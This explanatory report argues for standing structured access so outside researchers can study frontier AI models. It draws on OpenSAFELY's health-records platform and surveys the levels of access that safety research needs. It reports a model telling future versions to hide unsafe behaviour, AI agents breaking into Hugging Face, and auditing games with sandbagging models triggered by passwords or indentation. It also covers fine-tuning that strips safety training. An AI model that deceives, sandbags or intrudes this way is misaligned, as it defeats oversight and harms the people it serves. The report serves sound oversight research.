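# Standing Structured Access to Frontier AI Models for External Safety Researchers

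## What is standing structured access?

Standing structured access is a proposed arrangement that lets outside researchers examine the most capable AI models. The developer keeps the model, and approved researchers work on it through an interface that sets what each may do. Both sides agree on the terms before any particular question comes up.

GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model from OpenAI, is a case where standing structured access would matter. During training, the model began leaving instructions for its future versions, advising them to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. OpenAI published that finding itself, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which draws on TechCrunch. Suppose a university group suspects that the released model still does something similar. The group can question the model and read the answers, but to get much further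 it would need the training records, earlier saved versions of the model and a view of what the model computes before it answers. OpenAI holds all of those, so the group would have to ask for access and negotiate.

Outside researchers sometimes get access after something has gone wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from another nonprofit. They first had two days on site, and two further invitations brought the total to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below that of human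 researchers. More time might not have changed that, since the logs were too much for three people anyway, but six days left little time to check what the agents reported.

Having had access in the past does not guarantee future access either. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had typically tested new models before their release. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their latest models from the institute until US authorities had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites unnamed sources quoted by Politico, and neither company had confirmed the request when the article appeared.

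### What the developer holds

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Today, frontier models are usually large language models, programs that have learned from enormous amounts of text how to continue a text. Training stores what the model learns in its weights, a very large set of numbers. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it.

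When the model processes an input, it combines the input with its weights in many successive layers of arithmetic. The intermediate values are called activations. The weights stay the same between conversations, while the activations are computed anew for each input. Together they make up the model's internals. Many recent models also write out some reasoning in words before they answer, which researchers call the chain of thought. It is much easier to read than activations, but it may not fully describe the computation behind the answer.

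Deployment data are records of a model's real use, such as conversations, agent logs, safety flags and incident reports. Even a researcher with a complete copy of the model's weights could not tell from them how often a dangerous behaviour has occurred among actual users.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) distinguishes the model, which is the trained network, from the system, which combines the network with a user interface, data pipelines and safety filters. The public uses the system, so when a chat product refuses a request, an outside tester may be unable to tell whether the refusal came from the model or from a filter.

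Most developers of frontier models keep the weights closed and sell use of the model through an online service. *Structured Access for Third Party Research* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) gives two reasons: gating a model makes misuse easier to prevent and the model easier to commercialise. A refusal to share can serve either purpose, and an outsider can rarely tell which. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) points out that once people can download a model, copies can spread worldwide and nobody can retract them, so one bad release decision may pose a threat indefinitely.

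Developers apply the same caution to people who only want to test the model. Hurel and her co-authors wrote their report for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, with support from Google and after workshops that included frontier developers. They describe a stalemate in which developers restrict access over security concerns while evaluators lack the information they need. Google has an interest in how the stalemate is described, but evaluators also took part in the workshops, and their complaint is much the same.

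### Shevlane's proposal

In *Structured access*, Toby Shevlane (2022) proposed an alternative to what then looked like a choice between two bad options. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, his summary of the paper, describes both. A developer could publish a model for anyone to download, which would help both researchers and harmful users. Or it could withhold the model, which would prevent outsiders from ever gaining the understanding they would need to make it safe. Developers had withheld many of the most capable models of the preceding year.

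Under structured access, people use a model through its developer, without getting a copy of the weights. According to the paper's abstract, the developer must restrict how people use the system and stop them from getting around the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. The developer keeps the weights because someone who had them could retrain the model on a private computer until the restrictions no longer worked.

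Shevlane was partly describing something that already existed. OpenAI offered GPT-3, then its language model, through an application programming interface (API), which let customers' software send inputs to the model and receive its outputs. OpenAI's rules forbade certain uses, such as targeted political advertising, and the company could watch for violations and cut off violators. Because customers had no copies of the model, OpenAI could also narrow or withdraw the service if the model turned out to do harm. Shevlane connects this to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that a technology's effects are already irreversible by the time they become apparent.

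Shevlane wanted people to "use and study" models this way, but studying them required more access than GPT-3's interface gave. Researchers had already done a lot with inputs and outputs alone, such as testing how truthful the model's answers were. Shevlane suggested that developers also offer saved versions from earlier stages of training, so that outsiders could follow how a behaviour developed, and give researchers special logins with deeper access than commercial customers have. He also suggested letting researchers analyse the inside of a model remotely by submitting code and getting back results, as they do in privacy-preserving analysis of health data. He wrote that it was an open research question how much of the internals a developer can expose this way before an attacker could reconstruct the model.

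A weakness of the proposal is that it leaves the developer in charge. The developer runs the interface and decides what counts as misuse, and an investigation that is awkward for the developer can look like misuse. Shevlane at least partly anticipated this. He suggested that developers might let a neutral third party decide which applications to permit, and that governments could require developers to open widely deployed models to outside study.

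Structured access has done well commercially, since the interface was also the product, but access for research has developed more slowly. Bucknall and Trager interviewed AI researchers and reviewed the literature, and concluded in 2023 that lack of access to relevant models frequently limited research and that the access researchers needed varied greatly by research area. They recommended a "research API" built for outside study. More than two years later, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) still found that outside evaluators got inconsistent access to models, limited and often unverifiable information about them, and days rather than weeks to do the work.

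### Four tests of standing access

An interface can be structured in Shevlane's sense and still be useless in an emergency, if nobody has permission to use it for the question at hand. The word "standing" adds a condition about time. Access is standing if it passes four tests before the question arises:

1. The developer and the researchers have agreed the terms, including what the researchers may examine and what they may publish.
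2. The technical route already works, and people have run real analyses through it.
3. The system logs every use.
4. The researchers already have approval.

The first test is harder to pass than it sounds. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let six people from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether models covertly pursue goals of their own, work inside the company for four months. Within three weeks the two sides were arguing in public about what they had agreed. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI considered the evaluation's whole scope to be one part of one model's training. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access. He said that assessors had the company's largest training run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research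 en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) notes that neither side has named a specific request that OpenAI refused, so it is hard to tell who is right. It would be better to settle such a dispute before a dangerous behaviour came to light.

An access route should be working before an incident happens, because building one takes time and people. Charnock and colleagues observe that the safeguards around deeper access require staff time and experience, and that developers may have few people with the right experience, who may have no time to spare. The usual reason to keep logs is security, since they record who connected and what they did. Logs could also protect readers of the research, because a complete record would show whether a team ran one analysis or forty before it found the result it published.

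Three familiar kinds of access do quite differently on these tests.

| | Terms agreed beforehand | Route already works | Every use logged | Users approved in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public API | The developer sets them alone | Yes | By the developer | As customers, not as researchers |
| One-off evaluation contract | For one subject and one period | For that period | Depends on the contract | Yes |
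| Downloadable model | A licence at most | Yes, on the user's own machines | No | No |

The public API resembles standing structured access in that it is always available and the developer can see what passes through it, but it lacks any agreement that covers safety research. In March 2024 more than 200 researchers signed an open letter warning that testers feared account bans and legal action if they probed models without explicit approval, as ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks* reported. Anthropic's programme for external researchers gives them credits, typically worth $1,000, but its standard usage policies still apply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025). Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) found that most developers did not make it clear enough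 which version of a model was answering and with which added filters, so researchers may not know what they are testing.

A one-off contract gives far deeper access than any public interface, but only for agreed claims, particular models and fixed periods. Under its contract, Apollo's team is to get relevant code and datasets, results from training runs and the ability to query intermediate versions of models. Transluce, another of OpenAI's assessors, has six weeks to review the company's own alignment evaluations (its tests of whether models behave as intended), according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The contract does not cover a new suspicion that arises after the six weeks, or one that arises during them about something else.

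A downloadable model gives a researcher full access without the structure. Nobody needs permission to use it and nobody can take the copy away, so it is the most dependable of the three kinds of access. However, there is no record of who is doing what with the model, and Kembery and colleagues argue that this kind of openness can leave decision-makers knowing less about how people use AI. A downloadable model also can't resolve the university group's suspicion, which is about a closed model. Experiments on an open model can suggest what to look for, but they can't establish whether the closed model does it.

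None of the four tests measures depth of access, meaning how much of the model a researcher can examine, from outputs alone to full inspection of the internals. Permanent, carefully logged access to an ordinary chat window could pass all four tests and still leave the group's question unanswered, so any agreement would have to specify depth separately.

### Studying a model and using it

People who call for "model access" often mean different things by it. In *Model access for third-parties*, Cleo Nardo (2026) mostly means using a model as a worker. Nardo expects publicly available models to lag three to six months behind the companies' best internal models, and fears that outside safety groups will fall badly behind if insiders do their research with much stronger assistants. Nardo guesses that the insiders' relative advantage from AI help could grow from twofold to sixtyfold. That figure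 depends on a forecast of accelerating AI progress, but even someone who doubts the forecast can accept that a gap would hurt outside groups.

Studying a model requires different access from using it as a research assistant. According to a commenter on Nardo's post, researchers studying a model need to be able to fine-tune it (train it a little further on chosen examples), access its internals, and write the beginning of its answer to see how it continues. The commenter rates the two kinds of access as about equally important. A group that wants a research assistant wants the newest model, cheaply and in bulk, while a group investigating a behaviour needs the version that showed it to stay available after the company has moved on to the next one, because otherwise nobody can repeat the experiment.

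Standing structured access is mainly for studying models. In practice, studying a model can also involve using one, as the Hugging Face investigators found when they had more logs than they could read. Future investigators of strong models may well need a strong model to help them.

### Who chooses the question

An evaluation that a developer commissions also differs from research on a question an outsider has chosen. According to Hurel and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives outside assessors three functions: confirming that the developer's evaluations are sound, testing its safety claims with independent methods, and adding capacity where its own staff fall short. These functions are useful, and all of them start from the developer's own programme. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, an online forum post from 2024, already treated deeper access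 for safety researchers as a separate request from testing models before release.

In practice the distinction is less clear. Outsiders can propose questions, sometimes successfully, but the developer still decides which go ahead and how far. Apollo's pilot pursues a question that Apollo has worked on for years, and OpenAI has promised not to hide data merely because they are unfavourable. But after METR published its own proposal for an alignment assessment in October 2026, OpenAI said in a footnote that the work it had agreed to would be "less expansive", as Mother Jones reports. Some of the work is mainly for the developer. The "primary audience" for Goodfire, the fourth of the assessors, is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

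Nobody has commissioned the university group to investigate its suspicion about GPT-5.6 Sol. The group would need an arrangement that lets an approved researcher bring a question and start work on it the same week, even if the developer did not ask for it and perhaps would rather not see it answered.

The natural comparison is OpenSAFELY, the British platform that let researchers analyse health records during COVID-19 without seeing them. The records were important to study but too sensitive to hand out, and much the same is true of a frontier model. OpenSAFELY dealt with this problem under time pressure.

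## How did OpenSAFELY open health records without handing them over?

Nearly everyone in England has a medical record with a general practitioner (GP), or family doctor, that lists diagnoses, prescriptions and test results, often going back decades. Together these records can show who is most at risk from a disease, but they also hold some of the most private facts about people. Earlier plans to copy them into a central database and pass them on caused such alarm that 3 million people opted out of research, according to the Bennett Institute's *The past, present and future of OpenSAFELY*. The institute, a group of researchers and software developers at the University of Oxford, leads work on OpenSAFELY.

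OpenSAFELY leaves the records in the data centres of TPP and Optum (formerly EMIS), the two main suppliers of record software to GP practices. Researchers send their code there and get back tables and graphs.

### One study, step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people who took atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug, were less likely to die of COVID-19. She first needs approval from a research ethics committee and from NHS England, the public body responsible for the service. Then she writes code that selects the patients and the facts she needs about each. She also needs codelists, which list the clinical codes for conditions such as diabetes. She can often reuse lists that earlier researchers published.

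OpenSAFELY allows a researcher's dataset only one row per patient. The Bennett Institute's *How (and why) we work with patient-level data in OpenSAFELY* (2026) gives the example of a patient with three atorvastatin prescriptions in 2025. That patient's row might hold the number of prescriptions and the dates of the first and last, but not the date of the second. The institute uses this rule mainly so that researchers extract only what their analysis needs. However, researchers interested in the exact sequence of events have to rework their question until it fits into one row.

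So far the researcher hasn't seen any records. She tests her code on her own computer with dummy data, which are random data with the same structure as the real dataset. In *OpenSAFELY*, Nab, Schaffer and colleagues (2024) point out that dummy data don't reproduce the relationships between variables in real records, so a dummy patient aged 20 might be as likely to have dementia as one aged 90. A successful test shows that the code runs but provides no evidence about atorvastatin. Synthetic data, which imitate a real dataset, would be more realistic, but they usually derive from real records and might reveal information from them, so the builders decided against using them.

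Once the code works, she stores it on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and submits a job, which is a request to run the code on real records. The platform's software sends the code to the data centre, where it runs without her involvement. If the study uses both companies' records, the same code runs in both places and she combines the results. She may keep the code private while she works on it, but she must publish it when she shares her results or within 12 months of its first run on real data, whichever comes first.

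The results appear in Airlock, a viewing tool inside the secure environment. There the researcher can look at tables, graphs and error logs, but she can't open the dataset behind them. Before she can use a table in a paper, it has to go through output checking, a review for anything that could identify a patient. Even a table of totals can identify someone. If it shows one man over 90 with a rare blood disease in a small area, his neighbours may know who he is. Two trained checkers grade each file as approved, approved subject to change, or rejected, and nothing leaves until both have approved it. The Bennett Institute counted 12,700 checked outputs across 1,100 requests. Most requests took less than seven days, and very little of that time was spent checking, since most checks took less than half an hour.

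Finally, anyone can look the study up. According to OpenSAFELY's documentation, the platform keeps permanent public logs showing who asked to run which code on patient data, when, and who released the results. The team set up the public page for these jobs in late 2020, partly because privacy campaigners had asked for it.

### Why removing names was not enough

The usual way to protect patients in research is to pseudonymise their records by removing names, addresses and dates of birth. Researchers may then receive an extract of the records or browse them in a trusted research environment, a secure computing system where approved researchers analyse sensitive data without the data leaving it. OpenSAFELY is a trusted research environment that holds pseudonymised records, but its builders don't rely on pseudonymisation to protect patients.

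A detailed medical history can identify a person without a name. According to OpenSAFELY's detailed description of the platform, someone could find a celebrity's whole record by searching for facts that are already public. For example, a newspaper might report the months in which a politician gave birth and broke her wrist. Very few records would match both, and hers would also contain medical details she had not made public. Sending out an extract of the data is riskier still, because nobody can see what the recipient searches for. The builders therefore wanted researchers to see as little of the raw data as possible, and wanted a record of everything the researchers did.

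OpenSAFELY aims to be "provably trustworthy". Most trusted research environments publish a list of approved projects, and the public has to trust that the researchers kept to them. OpenSAFELY also publishes the researchers' code, so an outsider can check whether a team approved for one purpose searched the records for something else.

Dummy data make it possible to publish the code safely. When researchers write code while looking at real patient records, private details can end up in the code or its comments, and somebody has to check every file before publication. Code written against random data can't contain those details, so nobody needs to check for them. Nab and colleagues found that all 59 completed papers from the platform indexed by January 2024 had shared their code, compared with fewer than 0.5% of medical research papers generally. The platform makes sharing compulsory, so the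 100% mainly shows that the rule works. They acknowledge that sharing code doesn't make it good, but it lets others find the mistakes. The log also makes it harder to try many analyses and report only the one that worked.

"Provably" is still a strong word, because members of the public can inspect the code in the log but have to trust that the log is complete and that the data centre runs the software the team has published.

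The design convinced people who had opposed earlier schemes. The British Medical Association (BMA), which represents doctors, the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) and the privacy campaigners medConfidential wrote formal letters of support. In 2021 health bodies commissioned citizens' juries to examine several pandemic data schemes. The Bennett Institute reports that 77% of jurors were very much in support of OpenSAFELY and 87% wanted it to continue after COVID-19.

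### Seven weeks in 2020

According to *OpenSAFELY* (Morley, 2021), the Oxford group spent 17 March 2020, six days after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, collecting ideas. The next day its director, Ben Goldacre, and Liam Smeeth of the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine proposed the platform to the government. On 20 March the group raised the idea with TPP in the last ten minutes of a call about something else, and TPP's head of research agreed. The developers committed the first line of code on 31 March. The team had ethics approval and data agreements by 14 April and posted its first paper on 7 May.

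OpenSAFELY was set up very quickly. People usually say it took 42 days, though they don't all count the same thing. Alex Walker, the lead researcher, told NHS England's *OpenSAFELY* that the platform was created 42 days after the first meeting about it. TPP counts 42 days "from drawing board to first publication". By Morley's dates, 48 days passed between the call with TPP and the paper.

*Risk factors for excess all-cause mortality during the first wave*, a separate study of GP records, reports that the first version of the *OpenSAFELY* paper covered 17.4 million adults and 5,683 deaths in hospital. The version published in *Nature* in July 2020 (Williamson, Walker and colleagues, 2020) covered 17,278,392 adults and 10,926 deaths from COVID-19 in any setting. Only two of its authors ran code on the platform.

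The study reported hazard ratios, which compare the rates at which people in two groups die. Men died at 1.59 times the rate of women after adjustment for age, illness and the other factors in the study. People aged 80 or over died at about 20 times the rate of people in their fifties. The ratio was 1.48 for Black people and 1.45 for South Asian people, compared with white people, and 1.79 for the most deprived fifth of the population compared with the least deprived. Williamson and colleagues found that existing illness explained only a small part of the higher death rates among ethnic minorities and in poorer areas, though many had suspected it was the cause.

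The results were hard to interpret even with 17 million records. Only 17% of London practices were in the data, although many of the early cases were in London, and about a quarter of the records lacked the patient's ethnicity. Current smokers at first seemed to be at lower risk than people who had never smoked, with a ratio of 0.89. The researchers traced most of this to their adjustment for chronic lung disease. Smoking causes lung disease, so the adjustment had removed some of the harm they were trying to measure. When they adjusted only for age, sex, deprivation and ethnicity, the ratio was 1.07, too close to 1 to show a difference either way.

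EMIS later joined as the second health records company. In February 2021 the team ran one analysis across both companies' systems for the first time, and the resulting paper on vaccination covered 57.9 million patients, over 95% of the population of England.

Work on vaccination also had one of the clearest effects on policy. Nine days after the first patient had a dose, the team published live figures on who was getting vaccinated. According to the Bennett Institute's *Essential infrastructure* (2026), the figures showed lower rates among Black communities, people with severe mental illness and people with learning disabilities, and helped the health service decide where to send its outreach. In April 2026 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry named OpenSAFELY among several systems that had contributed to the country's work on vaccines and treatments. The institute calls this recognition that the platform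 was essential, which is a stronger claim than saying it was one of several contributors.

### What existed before the emergency

Nobody had prepared OpenSAFELY for a pandemic, but a great deal of what it needed was already there.

The records themselves mattered most. TPP's system had been in clinical use since 1998, kept its data centrally and stored diagnoses and prescriptions as standard codes that a computer can count. Researchers had used its data before. Two companies held nearly all of England's GP records, so the team needed to work with two technical partners rather than thousands of practices.

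NHS England, a public body, also became the data controller, which made it legally responsible for how the service used personal data. The health secretary could issue emergency notices under existing regulations on patient information, which gave NHS England a legal basis to use the records for COVID-19. The team still needed ethics approval and agreements with the data holders, but it did not have to wait for a new law.

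The right people also already knew each other. Goldacre's group employed software developers alongside medical researchers, and Smeeth's had worked with GP records for over a decade. TPP had its own research team and had earlier changed its software to implement a prescription saving that Goldacre's group had found. In HETT's *The OpenSAFELY collaborative*, a TPP employee recalls that the company's directors agreed to the project in about 30 seconds. Both sides started without funding, and the Oxford group got its first research grant only later in 2020, after months of trying. It must have helped that none of the early questions was about TPP's own conduct, whereas questions about an AI model are often about the conduct of its developer.

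A team wrote the software and got the permissions during the crisis, so having a finished platform beforehand was not strictly necessary. But seven weeks would not have been enough if the records had been on paper or if there had been no legal route to the data. This suggests that the most urgent things to prepare are those that take years to create, such as usable records and a body with authority over them.

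The seven-week wait also did harm. By 6 May the UK had counted 30,615 deaths from COVID-19, though nobody can say how many of them an earlier answer would have prevented. Once the platform existed, the first vaccination figures took nine days. This suggests that later questions go faster when access is in place, though the comparison isn't entirely fair, because counting vaccinations is easier than estimating risks of death and everyone knew the vaccines were coming.

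For most of 2020, researchers could use OpenSAFELY only with close help from its core technical team. The first outside users, analysts from the health service's technology unit NHSX, started in October. An outside group with an urgent question in May would have had to wait or persuade a member of the team to help. OpenSAFELY is also a single case, and people remember it because it worked. If a similar project failed that spring because no company was willing to take part, there is probably no published account of it.

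### Queues and permitted questions

The emergency made the platform possible, but the legal basis limited researchers to questions about COVID-19. The expiry of the original notice put the whole operation at risk, and the team had to work with the government to keep it going. In his 2024 review of the health service, Lord Darzi called the platform extraordinary and its potential "largely untapped".

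NHS England announced in November 2023 that it would open OpenSAFELY to other diseases. The government issued the necessary legal directions in July 2025, and applications first opened in February 2026, according to the Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY news* (2026). They closed at the end of April. Each project now costs £25,000. In August a panel of GP representatives supported a University of Nottingham study of a test for bowel cancer, according to NHS England's *PAG minutes 11 August 2026* (2026). The panel's support came almost three years after NHS England's announcement, although the same software had produced its first study within weeks.

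Existing users have also had to wait. In July 2024, OpenSAFELY (2024) wrote to them that the service was "effectively - temporarily - closed". NHS England had not finished its data agreements with the record companies. The team had also found a gap in its handling of patients who opt out. If a patient moved from a TPP practice to an EMIS practice and opted out there, TPP would not know. The team decided to remove everyone who had moved between the two systems and to stop all analyses until it had done so. This delayed researchers, but a platform that depends on public trust could hardly keep using records that patients had asked it not to use. Because OpenSAFELY keeps the code, researchers could also rerun a study later to see whether leaving out these patients had changed the result.

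According to the same letter, the platform could not yet allow certain kinds of machine learning because nobody had worked out how to check their outputs. A checker can spot a risky number in a table, but a trained model may have memorised patient details that no checker can see. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) criticises a model trained on patient records elsewhere in the health service, calling such a model "a multi-gigabyte blob which may include patient data". The group wants researchers to test models inside the secure environment and take out only findings they can explain.

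Researchers can't use dummy data to find out whether enough patients have a rare condition to make a study worthwhile, and debugging code takes longer when they can't see the real data. To help, the institute offers an online tool that shows how often GPs use each clinical code. It also pairs new users with experienced ones.

By spring 2026 researchers had run more than 200 projects on the platform. But it was reaching far fewer records than before, because Optum's half was closed to researchers as of January while the company and NHS England settled the funding. A contract notice on Find a Tender (2025), the government's procurement site, lists a price of £2.27 million for redeveloping that half over up to a year. The wider service is a pilot, due to end on 31 March 2027 unless the health secretary extends it. Minutes from OpenSAFELY (2026) record that NHS England's contract for the service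 was due to expire in November 2026 and that the parties were hurrying to renew it.

### Who controls the records

By law, each GP practice is the data controller for its patients' records. The 2025 directions required practices to join the expanded service, and some GPs objected. Commenting on Pulse's article *GPs instructed to make anonymised patient data available for research*, one asked how a doctor with no say over who used the data could still be its controller. Another thought GPs were left with only the bad parts of the role, such as fines for data breaches.

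In the article they were commenting on, the BMA's GP committee had already given a partial answer, saying that researchers could not reach a practice's data until the practice had signalled its approval. A practice with concerns can also switch off access, according to *NHS OpenSAFELY* (2025), a question-and-answer sheet on the service. By January 2026 over 80% of practices had agreed to take part. NHS England decides on individual studies after two advisory groups, one of them the profession's, have reviewed them. The complaint is therefore partly right, because doctors can advise on studies and opt out but don't make the final decision.

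In *Data sovereignty and stewardship*, Ali (2026), a trainee GP writing about health service data in general, objects to a proposal to move control of records from clinicians to politicians. OpenSAFELY's technical safeguards would not settle that dispute, because they limit what a researcher can see no matter who approves the research.

Patients can refuse too, by registering an opt-out with their practice. In a future public health emergency, the service may temporarily override these opt-outs, but NHS England must first seek agreement from the BMA and the RCGP.

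## Which safety questions cannot be answered through a public interface?

OpenSAFELY gives every researcher much the same thing, a table with one row per patient, but researchers who study AI models need different kinds of access for different questions. A researcher can find out whether a chatbot will explain how to pick a lock by asking it. She needs more than its answers to find out why it refuses, or whether it would still refuse in a situation nobody has tried.

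### What each kind of access allows

The most basic access is sampling, which means sending the model a prompt and reading the output. A model writes its output one token (a short word or a piece of a longer one) at a time. Before each token, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, but a chat window shows only the token it produced. A researcher who can see the probabilities might find that the model had a 2% chance of answering "yes" to a dangerous request, which she would probably miss if she asked ten times.

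Fine-tuning a model on chosen examples can expose abilities it doesn't normally show. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but the models often keep the ability to fulfil them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) cites several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training.

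Some kinds of access involve other versions of the model or other parts of its output. The raw chain of thought can help a researcher tell whether a model failed at a task or declined to do it. She can use checkpoints, the versions a developer saves during training, to find out when a behaviour first appeared. She can also test a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse, or test the model with its surrounding filters switched off. Either of these last two kinds of access would be dangerous if given to someone who would misuse it.

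Researchers who can read activations often train a small program, called a probe, to predict something from them, such as whether the model is processing a true or false statement. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it. To test that, researchers have to change the activations, for example by setting some to zero, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. They may also want gradients, which measure how a small change to an input or a weight would alter the result. Software can follow gradients towards inputs that make the model fail, so researchers don't have to guess them.

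Finally, some useful information is held outside the model. Casper and colleagues call access to training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results "outside-the-box" access. If a model does something worrying, its training data may show whether it copied the behaviour from examples or arrived at it some other way.

People usually sort these methods into black-box, grey-box and white-box access, but they draw the lines differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box, while Charnock and colleagues count it as grey-box. Charnock and colleagues also count access to checkpoints, helpful-only versions and the raw chain of thought as black-box, because the researcher still sees only what the model writes. A test that is black-box by their definition can therefore require access that no ordinary customer has.

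### What researchers said they needed in 2023

For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager collected 66 safety papers from 2020 onwards and recorded how each team worked with its model. Bucknall also interviewed 12 AI researchers.

Of the 37 papers from industry, 26 studied models that the researchers or their employer had built. Academics wrote 18 papers, of which ten used open models and five used an API. None of the 25 papers on interpretability, which tries to explain how a model works inside, relied on an API alone. Neither did any of the 19 papers on aligning models with what users want. Nearly all the papers that did rely on an API alone evaluated how models behave.

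These counts describe what researchers did with the access they had, so they leave out abandoned projects. The interviews fill some of that gap. Seven interviewees, all mainly academics, said that access often decided whether a project went ahead. Eight complained that companies disclosed too little about their models. Bucknall and Trager give the example of a researcher who attributed a model's behaviour to a type of training that uses human feedback. The researcher learned after publication that the model had never been trained that way, so the explanation could not be right.

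Researchers who evaluate models had the fewest complaints because they were studying behaviour anyway. One saw "lots of low-hanging fruit" in tests that used only inputs and outputs, though they expected to need more access as models became more capable. Interpretability researchers needed almost every kind of access, but one was fairly confident that no method in the field could yet support firm claims about safety. These views come from only twelve people and date from 2023, which is a long time ago in AI research, but later experiments have given some support to the doubt about interpretability.

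### What a finite number of tests can prove

Casper and colleagues argue that sampling can show that a failure exists but can't show that none does. A tester can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. If a model misbehaves on one input in a million, someone who tries 10,000 inputs at random has a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Testers can improve their odds by looking where they expect trouble, but that doesn't help with a failure nobody has thought of.

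Evidence from inside the model could fill part of this gap. Casper and colleagues describe an auditor who worries that a model panders to users' political views. Sampling can only give her conversations in which it doesn't seem to. She would have better evidence if a classifier trained on the model's activations couldn't predict whether the user is conservative or liberal, because a model that doesn't represent the user's politics can hardly pander to them.

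The example works only if the classifier fails, and even a failure may only mean that the classifier is poor. If the classifier succeeds, which seems likely when a user has just stated her politics, the auditor learns only that the model could pander. The auditor would have to change the activations to find out whether it does. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect.

They also argue that inside access makes failures easier to find. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, both closed models, came from researchers who used gradients to find an attack on an open model and then tried it on the closed one. This supports the point about gradients, but it also shows that outsiders can get some of the benefit by studying open models.

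Three of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, which would gain from deeper access. The argument about finite testing doesn't depend on who makes it, but the paper's claims about how much white-box methods would help in practice need experimental support.

### Three levels of access

Charnock, Casper and colleagues combine the different kinds of access into three levels for outsiders who test models for dangerous capabilities. They believe these levels match standards in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

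Access Level 1 (AL1) is black-box access as Charnock and colleagues broadly define it. Evaluators can read the raw chain of thought, test checkpoints and helpful-only versions, and turn filters off. They also get basic facts about the training data and at least 20 working days for the evaluation. Charnock and colleagues think this might be enough to evaluate a minor update to an existing model. AL1 gives evaluators far more access than a public interface does, and more time than they have often had.

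AL2 adds fine-tuning, output probabilities, control over how the model picks its next token, and a detailed description of the developer's own tests. The paper suggests AL2 for models much more capable than their predecessors, and says developers could provide it today without serious security risks. AL3 adds activations and gradients, a detailed breakdown of the training data, the developer's full internal test reports, and more than 20 days to use them. According to the paper, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model as of January 2026.

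The levels combine kinds of access that a developer could offer separately. A developer worried about revealing its training data could still allow fine-tuning. But Charnock and colleagues warn that one kind of access often can't replace another, and that extra information is of little use if evaluators have no time to read it.

### What happened when auditors got more access

Researchers can test whether access matters by running an auditing game. One team trains a model with a hidden flaw, and other teams try to find the flaw without knowing what it is. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this with a model that had a hidden objective. The model had learned to exploit weaknesses in how training scored its answers, and the researchers had also trained it to conceal this.

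*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of the four teams found the objective. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) adds that the auditors had varying degrees of access, and that asking the model directly did not work, while tools for interpreting its internals could recover the objective. The game showed that people who were not involved in a model's training can uncover a concealed objective. With only four teams and one model, it could not show how much of the success was due to access.

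The UK's AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic later ran a harder game. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes five models, two of which had learned to sandbag, or perform below their real ability in tests. One, Cedar, imitated a much smaller model unless the prompt contained a password. The other, Oak, did badly only on hacking tasks, and only when the list of available tools had its usual four-space indentation. The trainers gave two of the three harmless models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

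The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes on the activations. They judged only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three harmless models and declared Cedar "the only model that should be deployed". A probe had pointed to deception in Cedar across many tasks, but probes also reacted to the double negatives in other models, and the auditors didn't trust the results.

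They then got another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models. They trained Cedar on a single correct solution to a test problem, and its scores jumped. Their estimate of the chance that it was sandbagging rose from 25% to 96%. However, they also became less suspicious of Oak, so they ended up classifying only two of the five models correctly. They had run out of time to fine-tune Oak on hacking tasks. Later analysis found that doing so would have raised its score on those tasks by about 35 percentage points.

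The extra access clearly exposed Cedar, although the auditors also had more time by then. It helped less in judging harmless models, because some of them also improved with training. The rules also favoured the probes, since the trainers could prepare their models to fool black-box methods but could not train them directly against tools that read the models' internals. Taylor and colleagues caution that they can't estimate detection rates from one team of auditors and ten models, five of which came from an easier practice game.

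For the much larger AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or inventing citations. They trained the models not to admit the behaviour and set an AI agent to investigate each one. A run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten guesses was right.

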